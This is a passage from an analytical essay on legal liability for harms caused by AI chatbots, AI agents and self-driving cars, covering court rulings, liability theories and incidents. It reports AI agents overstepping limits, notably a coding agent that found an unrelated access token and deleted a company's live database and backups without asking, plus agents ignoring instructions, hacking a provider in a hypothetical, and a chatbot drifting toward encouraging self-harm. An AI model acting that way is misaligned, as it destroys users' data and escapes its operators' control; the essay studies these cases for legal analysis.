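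Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, said this in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". Schneier attributes that description of the chatbot to the airline, but it was Rivers's. Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

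Rivers found Air Canada itself negligent, rather than vicariously liable, because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Yet he had almost no evidence about how the airline had built or tested the chatbot, and the airline did not even explain what kind of system it was. He relied mainly on the misleading answer and on his view that there was no reason a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. In practice, this comes close to making a company pay for whatever its chatbot gets wrong.

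The decision has limited weight. It does not bind other courts, and the airline's duty of care was easy to establish because Moffatt was a customer. Sookman (2024), in a commentary also called *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the decision as a small step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

In a German case from 2026, a publishing house and its subsidiary, both strangers to Google, sued the company over an AI-written search summary. When people searched for the publisher together with the German word for "scam", the summary began with "Yes" and accused the publisher of dubious business practices, such as luring customers into subscriptions. It had confused the publisher with unrelated firms. Its first source was a law firm's warning that mentioned neither the publisher nor the subsidiary.

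On 28 May, the Munich regional court (LG München I, 2026) decided that the summary was Google's own statement. The judges noted that Google's system had organised and worded the answer, and had added claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Only Google could influence the algorithms. The judges also considered that, if Google were not liable, the publishers could not sue the linked websites instead, because those websites had never made the accusations.

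Google replied that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that users' ability to disprove a false statement does not usually excuse whoever made it. It added that the summaries would be much less useful if users had to check every link. Google maintains that its summaries "reflect" information already on the web, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). The court found that this summary did not, though most others may.

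The court ordered Google not to repeat the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. German law does not require fault for such an order, so the court did not decide whether a careful company would owe damages. Xpert.Digital (2026) reports that Google has said it will appeal. The cost of a general rule of this kind is also unclear. Schneier's estimate that Google produces 16,000 mistaken summaries every second applies a 10% error rate to all of its searches, although not every search produces a summary.

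Four days later, the Berlin regional court LG Berlin II (2026) rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims that a company in a perfume group had brought over AI-generated search results on imitation scents. The judges thought users understood the summaries as drawn from other people's websites, according to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). The two cases arose under different laws, so both results could stand, but the courts seem to disagree about whose words an AI summary contains.

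Treating the output as the company's own removes the need to ask whether the software did anything wrong. This approach works well when a company publishes the output on its own website. It is harder to apply to the agent that allegedly hacked a booking system, because the user set the goal and the developer's model chose the method, so the user and the developer could each say the other was responsible for the act.

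### Dogs and wolves

Some lawyers think an animal is a better comparison than an employee. Under the traditional common-law rule, someone who keeps a wild animal, such as a wolf, must pay for the injuries its wildness causes, however strong the cage was. A dog's owner is strictly liable only if they had reason to know that dog was unusually dangerous. Otherwise the victim has to prove the owner was careless, though many American states have stricter laws on dog bites.

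This removes the baseline problem, because nobody asks whether the dog behaved as a reasonable dog would. It also produces a fairly sensible rule for agents. A developer whose tests show that its model breaks into other computers is much like the owner of a dog that has already bitten someone. The developer can also learn a good deal about every copy of a model by testing one, whereas one dog's bite reveals little about other dogs. But an owner who doesn't know about the danger is safer in court, so the rule could discourage developers from looking for it.

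Jordi Weinstock, the Harvard lecturer quoted earlier on subagents, has developed the comparison with two colleagues. In Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*, he sorts agents by how dangerous they are and how closely they are tied to a responsible person. Air Canada's chatbot is a Pomeranian because it can do little harm and has an obvious owner. A military AI system is a pit bull because it is dangerous but has an owner. An agent that empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet and cannot be traced to anyone is a wolf, because it is dangerous and has no owner. His wolf differs from the one in the common-law rule, which has a keeper whom the victim can sue.

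The classification is useful for deciding how much access to give an agent. Weinstock suggests that a bank's website could refuse entry to any agent without the equivalent of a collar naming its owner. The comparison works less well as a rule of liability. Animals injure people and damage property, but they don't sign contracts or mislead customers on their owners' behalf. In Ramakrishnan's example, the owner of a talking parrot owes nothing to people who lose money by following its stock tips. The law on animals also focuses on the keeper, but a developer has far more influence over a model that it trained and still updates than a breeder has over how a dog behaves years later.

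### Why a business should bear its losses

Enterprise liability makes a business bear the losses it typically causes, and it doesn't depend on comparing AI agents to people or animals. One reason for it is fairness, since a business that takes the profits should not leave the costs to strangers. The other reasons are to prevent losses and to spread them.

Suppose 10,000 firms use the same cost-cutting agent, and each year it destroys 20 clinics' archives, each worth $1 million. The developer could spend $3 million on a safeguard that stops the agent from deleting the last copy of a file. If the firms built their own safeguards at $1,000 each, they would spend $10 million. A developer that had to pay for the $20 million in yearly losses would have a strong reason to build the safeguard. It could add the cost of any losses it couldn't prevent to its price. Even the full $20 million would come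 to $2,000 per customer, which is easier for a firm to bear than a $1 million loss is for a clinic.

The Cato Institute's *Should Automakers Be Responsible for Accidents?* uses this reasoning to argue that carmakers should pay for car accidents, since they are best placed to reduce and insure against the costs. A car's price would then include the expected cost of its accidents. An automated car that crashed less often would be cheaper than a conventional one, which would encourage people to switch.

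### Abraham and Rabin's fund for automated vehicles

*Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility* (Abraham and Rabin, 2019) offers the most detailed plan of this kind. Abraham and Rabin expect lawsuits over defects to become needlessly expensive once software does nearly all the driving, because each case would need experts to argue over whether a better algorithm was possible. They propose a national fund that would pay people for bodily injuries "arising out of the operation" of a highly automated vehicle, without requiring them to prove a defect or carelessness. The fund would start once such vehicles made up 25% of registered vehicles in the United States. It would not cover cars in which a human must take over when asked, since people would then argue over who had been driving.

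Passengers, pedestrians and cyclists could all claim, for these amounts:

| Loss | Payment from the fund |
|---|---|
| Medical costs | No limit, apart from small contributions by the patient |
| Lost wages | Up to $1 million, rising with inflation |
| Pain and suffering from listed lasting injuries | Up to $500,000 |
| Death | Up to $1 million to the heirs |
| Damage to property | Nothing |

In return, victims would give up the right to sue the manufacturer, even over an ordinary defect such as failed brakes. They could still seek punitive damages for outrageous conduct if state law allowed it, and could sue outsiders such as a hacker who caused the crash. The fund would not cover injuries caused by the owner's modifications or by the owner's negligence, such as failing to install software updates. It also would not cover the rare pedestrian who stepped directly in front of a vehicle.

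Manufacturers would pay for all of this. At first, each would pay according to its market share. Once there was enough data, each would pay according to how often and how badly its vehicles injured people. The second stage matters for safety because, under the first, a careful manufacturer would pay as much as a careless one of the same size.

Abraham and Rabin consider making vehicle owners buy insurance for these injuries instead, but reject the idea because the manufacturer, not the people in the car, controls how it drives. A manufacturer that has to pay even for accidents nobody can yet prevent has a reason to research ways of preventing them. Abraham and Rabin also expect a fund to waste less money, citing a 1986 study by the research organisation RAND, which found that injured people received only 52% of what was spent on car-accident lawsuits.

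Clifford Chance proposes something similar for high-risk AI agents, with compulsory insurance or a common fund, but would make the deployers pay. Either version would be harder to run for agents than for cars, because an agent's role in a harm may be much less obvious than a car's usually is. It may be hard to tell, for example, that a chatbot's advice caused a suicide or that an agent's message lost someone a contract. A fund limited to bodily injury would also give the clinic nothing for its records.

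The greatest difference is how much the user controls. A passenger in an automated car chooses little more than the destination, whereas the finance manager chose the agent's goal, deadline and password. If the fund excluded injuries caused by a user's negligence, as Abraham and Rabin's does for owners, it would have to investigate choices like these in many claims. The plan therefore seems better suited to delivery robots and other machines with a single manufacturer and little for the user to set. A typical agent combines one company's model with another company's software and a customer's instructions, and any of the three parties may have been best placed to prevent the harm.

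## Dividing responsibility among developer, deployer and user

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS in nine seconds. PocketOS is a small company whose software helps car rental firms manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, published an account of the deletion the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a test copy of PocketOS's system when a login credential failed to match. The agent searched for another and found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also allowed its holder to delete data at Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database. The agent used it to delete a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live data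 and its backups.

On Saturday morning people arrived to collect their cars, but the rental firms had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. By Sunday Railway had recovered the missing data. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the recovery took only 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, was in touch with Crane. So the lasting damage was probably modest, but the incident is still a useful test because at least four companies had some control over what happened.

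### What each company could have done

PocketOS controlled the token and its own backups. It could have kept the token off the machine where the agent was working and kept a recent copy of the database with another provider. Crane replies that Railway gave no warning of what the token could do and offered no way to limit it. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, disputes the second point, saying that customers could already create tokens limited to a single project. But he concedes that Railway did not make this option obvious, and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

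Railway also controlled what happened after a request to delete. It waited 48 hours before destroying a volume that a customer deleted through its website, but destroyed the data immediately if a program sent the same request through its API (the interface that lets software give commands). *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a post on Railway's help forum, describes how another customer deleted the wrong live database with this command eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that the API bypassed the safeguard, and quoted documentation warning that deletion was permanent. This evidence counts against both companies, since Railway knew that the delay was missing and PocketOS could have read about it.

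Railway added the 48-hour delay to its API within a week of the PocketOS incident, as its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced. American courts generally don't let a claimant use a later repair as proof of earlier carelessness. But a claimant would hardly need the API change as proof here, because Railway's website already had the delay, which showed that the precaution was possible and probably cheap.

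Cursor controlled which commands the agent could run without asking anyone. Crane quotes its documentation as promising guardrails against commands that could destroy live systems. He also lists earlier failures, including one from December 2025 in which an agent ran commands after its user had told it not to run any. PocketOS had also given the agent safety rules, but only as text for the model to read. Crane's best argument is that such rules are only advice, and that a real barrier must be in software the model cannot override.

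Anthropic controlled how the model was trained. It could perhaps have trained the model to stop and ask more reliably when a credential failed. But it knew less than the other three about what PocketOS stored and where. Leib asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, and his report contains no reply from either.

Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the data, and it produced a list of the rules it had broken, which he calls a confession. This list is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model generates such an explanation the same way it generates any other text. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's media and technology regulator, makes this point even about the reasoning a model writes before it acts. The record of the commands the agent ran is much better evidence.

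The labels developer, deployer and user fit this case poorly. Anthropic and Cursor were developers, PocketOS was both deployer and user, and Railway was none of the three. A court would have to look at what each company did.

### When several parties are at fault

Suppose an AI agent destroys an outsider's records, causing the outsider to lose $10 million. A court finds three companies careless and assigns 50% of the fault to the deployer, 30% to the developer and 20% to a cloud provider. The deployer is bankrupt, and its insurance policy excludes harm by AI agents.

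Under *several liability*, each company pays only its own share, so the victim collects $3 million from the developer and $2 million from the cloud provider but cannot recover the other $5 million. Under *joint and several liability*, each wrongdoer is liable for the whole loss. The victim can collect the full $10 million from whichever company has the money, though only once. A company that pays more than its share can then claim the excess from the others, which is called *contribution*.

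| Rule | Victim receives | Developer bears | Cloud provider bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays only its share | $5 million | $3 million | $2 million |
| Each is liable for the whole, and the two solvent companies split the deployer's share 30:20 | $10 million | $6 million | $4 million |
| Each is liable for the whole, but the developer pays first and can recover only the cloud provider's own share | $10 million | $8 million | $2 million |

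Joint and several liability shifts the loss of the deployer's missing $5 million from the victim to the other wrongdoers. The cloud provider might reasonably object that if the developer failed as well, a company with 20% of the fault would pay for everything. The usual answer is that the victim was not at fault at all. That answer is strongest when any one of the companies could have prevented the entire loss, as Railway could have with its delay. It is weaker when a company caused only a small, separate part of the damage, and courts usually limit that company's liability to that part.

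English law generally makes each wrongdoer liable for the whole of a shared loss, but American states vary. California applies the same rule to financial losses, but each defendant pays only its share of damages for pain and suffering. In Texas, a defendant is normally liable for the whole loss only if it bears more than 50% of the fault. None of the three companies in the example exceeds 50%, so a Texas victim could be left with $5 million.

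A careless claimant usually recovers less. If PocketOS sued Railway, a court could reduce its damages because PocketOS left such a powerful token where an agent could find it. The rental firms had no part in that decision, so it should not reduce their claims.

IMDA's working group considered a rule that would name one party to pay the victim first and then seek contributions from the rest. The victim would avoid a long technical argument about who caused what, but the companies would still have that argument among themselves, and the group expected it to be complex and slow. The group suggested choosing the party partly by financial strength. That seems sensible, because in the example a rule that named the deployer would leave the victim with nothing until someone else was made to pay.

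### How contracts move the loss

Companies rarely leave it to a judge to divide responsibility if they can agree on their shares beforehand. A *liability cap* limits what one party can claim from another, often to about what the customer paid in fees. An *indemnity* is a promise to cover someone else's losses. Terms of use can include a warning about a risk and a statement that the customer accepts it.

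Suppose the developer's contract caps its liability to the deployer at $200,000 and makes the deployer indemnify it against claims by outsiders. The victim never signed this contract, so under the rule of *privity*, neither term binds the victim. The developer still owes the victim its share, or the whole $10 million under joint and several liability. It can then claim on the indemnity, but a bankrupt deployer can pay very little of it.

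An indemnity can still indirectly hurt an outsider whom it does not bind. Suppose the deployer is not yet bankrupt and has $6 million, and each company is liable only for its share. Without the indemnity, the deployer pays its $5 million and the victim recovers everything. With it, the deployer owes $5 million to the victim and another $3 million to the developer, more than it can pay. If the two creditors divide the $6 million in proportion to their claims, the victim receives $3.75 million from the deployer and $8.75 million in total, which is $1.25 million less than without the indemnity.

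Customers are in a weaker position than outsiders because they agreed to the terms. Schneider (2025) reports in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* that Cursor's terms from June 2025 warned that AI suggestions might contain errors and left users with all the risks of using them. Such terms would hinder a claim by PocketOS, though a court might still have to decide whether a warning about suggestions covers a command that the agent runs itself. The rental firms had no contract with Cursor, so they had not agreed to its terms but also had no contractual rights to enforce against it. Their most direct claim was against PocketOS.

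Despite privity, IMDA's group thought a disclaimer might still affect whether a company owed an outsider a duty of care, or how far that duty went. Some members worried that every company in the chain would issue a disclaimer until the end user carried all the risk. Singapore already has statutes that restrict unfair terms, and the group wanted further study of where disclaimers should stop. Such limits would protect consumers more than they would protect the clinic in the cloud example, which would probably never see the terms.

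### *Mobley v. Workday*

A vendor can also argue that it only supplied the software and that its customer made the decision. Workday sells software that many employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through it and was rejected each time. He sued Workday for discrimination in a federal court in California. Workday replied that it was not his prospective employer.

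In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed much of the case to continue. She accepted that Workday could be an "agent" of the employers, acting on their behalf, because they had allegedly given it their traditional task of rejecting candidates. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed Mobley to pursue his age discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated against anyone.

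This reasoning makes it harder for a vendor to avoid liability by blaming its customers. A company that sells a spreadsheet is not usually responsible for how an employer ranks applicants in it, because the employer does the ranking. That defense weakens as the vendor's system makes more of the decision. The employer normally remains liable as well.

It is less clear how far the ruling applies beyond employment. Judge Lin relied on the wording of federal discrimination statutes, which define an employer to include its agents. No similar statute makes Cursor liable for deleting a customer's data, so a claimant would still need a contract, a defect or proof of carelessness. IMDA's paper lists the case alongside the unanswered question of whether companies that sell AI agents must now themselves comply with laws such as those against discrimination in hiring.

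### Three attempts to draw the lines

In 2026, lawyers and scholars tried several times to define more exactly who should answer for what. IMDA's paper, published in May, summarises discussions among more than 20 lawyers, academics and officials, including employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta. Yao's *Acting with AI* (2026), an academic proposal published in June, sorts harms by how the human and the agent worked together. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body, published the final text of its *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* on 7 July (Freshfields, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). It covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. The statement is guidance and does not bind courts (Stevens & Bolton, *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026).

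The Taskforce and most of the Singapore group think existing law can deal with many of these cases. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) quotes the Taskforce's description of English law as a "well-developed flexible common law system". SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) lists contract, negligence and product liability among the routes open to victims. On this approach, the rental firms would look first to their contracts with PocketOS, and PocketOS to its contracts with Railway and Cursor. The Singapore group was more worried about proof. Some members thought a claimant might find it nearly impossible to identify what had gone wrong inside a trained model. The cause was easier to prove in the PocketOS case, because one command did the damage and everyone could see it.

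To assess negligence, the Singapore group listed what each party controlled and asked what reasonable steps that party could have taken within that area. It applied this test to a hypothetical case in which a user, Alice, tells her agent to sign up for a popular class at midnight. A cloud provider that holds her details is down for maintenance and Alice is asleep, so the agent hacks the provider without asking her and exposes other people's data. The group noted that the agent's browser tool had worked properly, so the only question about the company that supplied it was whether it should have added safeguards.

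Railway could similarly argue that its API received a valid token and carried out a valid command. But the group also asked how far a company must guard against agents if it knows that they use its systems, or wants them to. Crane says that the day before the deletion, Railway was promoting a service for connecting AI agents. A court using the group's method would therefore probably expect Railway to have prepared for an agent's mistakes. It would also expect PocketOS to have managed the token better, and Cursor to have tested its approval system.

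Proving that Railway was careless would not be enough to give the rental firms a claim against it, because Singapore law also requires a sufficiently close relationship between the parties. The group doubted that the maker of Alice's agent had such a relationship with the cloud provider or with the people whose data leaked, since the maker might then owe a duty to the whole world. The rental firms could meet the same objection if they sued Railway, Cursor or Anthropic.

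Yao examines the particular step that caused the harm. A court would ask four questions of the agent's logs:

1. Did a human set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of smaller goals or commands connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's stated abilities and permissions?
4. Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary, such as doing something irreversible, without confirmation?

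In the PocketOS case, a human had set a task, and the agent deleted the volume to get past an obstacle. The token technically allowed the deletion, though nobody had granted it for that purpose. The deletion was hard to undo, and the agent did not ask anyone first. Yao would probably treat this as an authorised goal pursued by unauthorised means. One of his examples is an agent that was asked to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos and agreed to pay about $31,000 for a sponsorship while its user slept.

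For such cases Yao borrows from the law on independent contractors. Someone who hires a contractor to achieve a result, and leaves the methods to the contractor, is generally not liable for those methods. So PocketOS would not automatically be liable for the agent's choice to delete a volume. Responsibility would shift towards whoever built or deployed an agent that could take such a step without confirmation, here mostly Cursor. PocketOS could still share the fault if it had knowingly given the agent too much access.

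But a victim cannot sue an AI agent the way they could sue a careless human contractor. Yao addresses this by transferring liability to developers and deployers. That choice is reasonable, but it does not follow from the law on contractors, and it would not release PocketOS from its promises to the rental firms.

The three approaches differ most over Anthropic's responsibility. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026), the Taskforce thinks developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the chain. Some members of the Singapore group would expect model developers to guard only against general risks, while others thought developers had the most control and should do more. Yao would hold developers to a standard of care that includes confirmation before high-risk actions, though Cursor was better placed than Anthropic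 to build that confirmation step into this product.

How far the Taskforce's rule protects model developers depends on what counts as "unforeseeable". If the kind of harm is what matters, as Herbosch argues, accidental deletion was already foreseeable in April 2026, given the earlier incidents that Crane lists. That became harder to deny in September, when a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, according to *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026). The rule may therefore protect developers less than it seems to, though a claimant would still have to prove carelessness.

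They also differ over harm that occurs even though everyone was careful. The Singapore group did not settle this question. Some members objected that strict liability would treat a company that had invested in safety like one that had not, and others answered that both had chosen to release something they knew was unpredictable. Yao would impose strict product liability on the developer when an agent abandons the user's goal for one of its own, which he calls *autonomous drift*. His main example is a companion chatbot that gradually begins to encourage self-harm without being instructed to.

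Courts may find it hard to tell drift from an unauthorised means. A model can write a plausible reason for almost any step, and a court might read that reason as a connection to the user's goal. Developers would therefore have an incentive to build agents that always record one. Yao partly anticipates the problem of self-serving evidence, since he would let courts draw conclusions against a company that controlled the logs and kept poor ones, but a complete log can also contain a misleading explanation.

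He also gives Railway little attention because he focuses on the human and the agent. He mentions tool providers among those who may be liable for failing to limit an agent, but most of his proposed duties concern the agent's design. Even if Cursor had improved its confirmations and Anthropic had improved its model, a later agent might still have made the same mistake. A 48-hour delay at Railway would have protected the data from any of these agents.

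## Self-driving cars

At least four companies had some control over the command that wiped PocketOS's database, but no court has had to divide the blame among them. Police, prosecutors, juries and regulators have faced similar questions about automated cars since 2018. Their answers have varied widely, largely with how much of the driving a human was still supposed to do.

### The death in Tempe

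On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, was in the driver's seat. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents and does not assign legal fault.

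The car's sensors picked up Herzberg in plenty of time, when she was about 350 feet away.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The system reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | It switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
| 2.6 | It classifies her as a bicycle |
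| 1.5 | It classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, recognises an emergency and holds off braking |
| 0.2 | It sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it kept treating her as stationary or as travelling along the next lane while she walked into the car's path.

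Uber had built in the one-second delay before braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the system checked the hazard and the human had a chance to take over, but the system didn't warn the human that the delay had begun. Even after the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not if it could only make the collision less severe.

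The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both systems used radar on the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

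Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show. She looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and it named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

The NTSB also found that Uber's poor safety culture had contributed to the crash. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, and had no dedicated safety manager. In the year before the crash, it had caught 18 of its test drivers breaking its phone rules, yet investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked the video of Vasquez at work. The NTSB also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as factors.

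Prosecutors in the county where Herzberg died had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to Sheila Polk, the attorney for another Arizona county. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) reported, without explaining why, that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. After clearing the company, she returned the case to the original office, which charged Vasquez with negligent homicide.

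Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Billeaud and Snow, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*). Under the plea agreement, the conviction becomes a misdemeanour if she completes the probation (KTNV, *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*). The county attorney called the sentence appropriate (Newsday, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*).

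Uber had settled privately with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash, but only its employee was convicted. The criminal case took more than five years, while steps to prevent another crash were taken outside it much sooner. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, and when Uber resumed testing elsewhere, it left Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

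### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, although they had only limited control over it. Blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated the readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew that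 the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them.

Elish thinks such jobs set people up to fail. Someone who spends hours watching a machine that nearly always works becomes less attentive and less skilled, and then has a few seconds to deal with a situation the machine cannot handle. Google's car project decided it could not reasonably solve this "handoff problem" and stopped designing cars that relied on a human to take over in emergencies.

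Elish wrote before prosecutors charged Vasquez, and the article is about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, but the prosecution seems to bear out its warning. Still, Vasquez had more control than the phrase "moral crumple zone" suggests. Her job was to watch the road, and she could probably have prevented the death by doing so. During the second when the system held off braking, only she could have braked. But she didn't control the arrangement that made so much depend on her, including the disabled Volvo brakes, the braking delay that came without a warning, and the empty seat beside her. Even if she was to blame, the best objection to the outcome is that prosecutors charged her and nobody who had designed that arrangement.

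The same thing could easily happen with AI agents. If a firm requires a junior employee to approve several hundred steps an afternoon, the employee will soon approve them without much thought. The firm could then hold the employee responsible for any mistake, but the approvals would do little to prevent mistakes.

### Whom people blame

Awad et al. (2020) tested whether people blame humans more than machines when the two share the driving. Participants read about imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a backup whose job was to correct the main driver's mistakes, and either could be a human or a machine. They rated on 100-point scales how much each driver was to blame for the death and how much each had caused it.

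When only one driver made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. In other stories, the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the backup failed to step in, as happened in Tempe. In those stories, the machine received less blame than the human. In a study of 786 people, a machine driver received a blame score of 68 when its backup was another machine and 57 when its backup was a human, though it made the same mistake in both cases. Participants seemed to blame the machine less when a human had also failed.

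Awad and Levine infer that juries will be too lenient towards carmakers when both car and driver make mistakes, and that governments may therefore need to set safety standards in advance. They point out that American carmakers did little to protect occupants in a crash until regulation in the 1960s required them to do more.

The experiments give this conclusion only modest support. The human scored about 17 points higher than the machine in each of the first two studies. In the last study, which used realistic newspaper articles and a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, the difference was under three points. Participants also read a short story, whereas jurors hear days of evidence about a product's design. Still, the tendency also appears in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, where participants mainly blamed the driver even though they recognised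 that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot switched on. This driver-assistance system steers and controls the speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. His car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

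Earlier trials over Autopilot had involved injured drivers or their families, and in one a jury cleared Tesla after hearing that the driver had been drinking. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, *Benavides* was the first with a third-party victim. This difference probably mattered, because neither Benavides nor Angulo had agreed to Tesla's warnings or done anything careless.

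In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla, according to Marquette Law School (2025). It valued the victims' losses at $129 million. Tesla had to pay only its share of that, $42.6 million, with $19.5 million going to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. The jury also added $200 million in punitive damages, which were not reduced to Tesla's share because they depend on its own conduct. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that McGee had already settled with the victims and that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer.

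The victims argued that the car's design was defective because Tesla did not prevent drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, use a camera to check that they were watching, or make the car brake for hazards outside its lane. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, replies that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features. The brief adds that braking for objects beside the road could cause cars to stop for imaginary threats, and that large verdicts will discourage companies from adding safety features at all.

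The point about the accelerator is a serious objection to the claim about braking. It is less convincing against the other two claims, because McGee might not have relied on Autopilot in the first place if the car had blocked it on that road or detected his inattention earlier. The lack of the same protections in competitors' cars is also a weak defense if Tesla could have added them at reasonable cost.

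A federal judge upheld the verdict of about $243 million against Tesla in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) listed the case as pending in August. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the verdict or limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce the total to about $170 million.

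In the Tempe case, prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, so Vasquez was the only defendant. The Florida jurors could divide responsibility, and they assigned two-thirds to the driver and one-third to Tesla, whose share was still expensive. If the verdict is upheld, it will give carmakers a strong reason to check that drivers are paying attention. But it came more than six years after the crash, and Tesla sold many cars in the meantime.

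### What Cruise told the regulators

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a driverless taxi and fled. The taxi, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, braked but hit her. It then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise's staff showed officials a video of the crash the next day but did not tell them about the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, later said it had seen only the part up to the first stop. Cruise maintained it had played the whole video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that employees had hoped the video would make the events clear without explanation, and that a poor internet connection had interfered with the video. The investigators criticised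 the company's leadership and its "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that anyone had set out to deceive the regulators.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash because it considered the cars unsafe and because of the misleading account. The later financial penalties were all for poor disclosure. Cruise paid $112,500 to California's utilities regulator and $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency, to which it had sent reports that left out the dragging. Cruise also admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and paid a $500,000 criminal fine, under an agreement that let it avoid a conviction if it met certain conditions.

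A false report is much easier to prove than a badly designed driving system. The case against Cruise required proof of what the company knew and what it left out, not of what a reasonable engineer would have done about a pedestrian trapped under a car. With a duty to report, a company can therefore be held accountable even when its software is hard to judge. But fines of about $2.1 million were trivial for General Motors. The pedestrian's settlement was reportedly worth between $8 million and $12 million, and losing the permits did far more damage than the fines or the settlement. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

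### Britain's answerable company

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 determines in stages who is accountable for a self-driving car before the car reaches the road.

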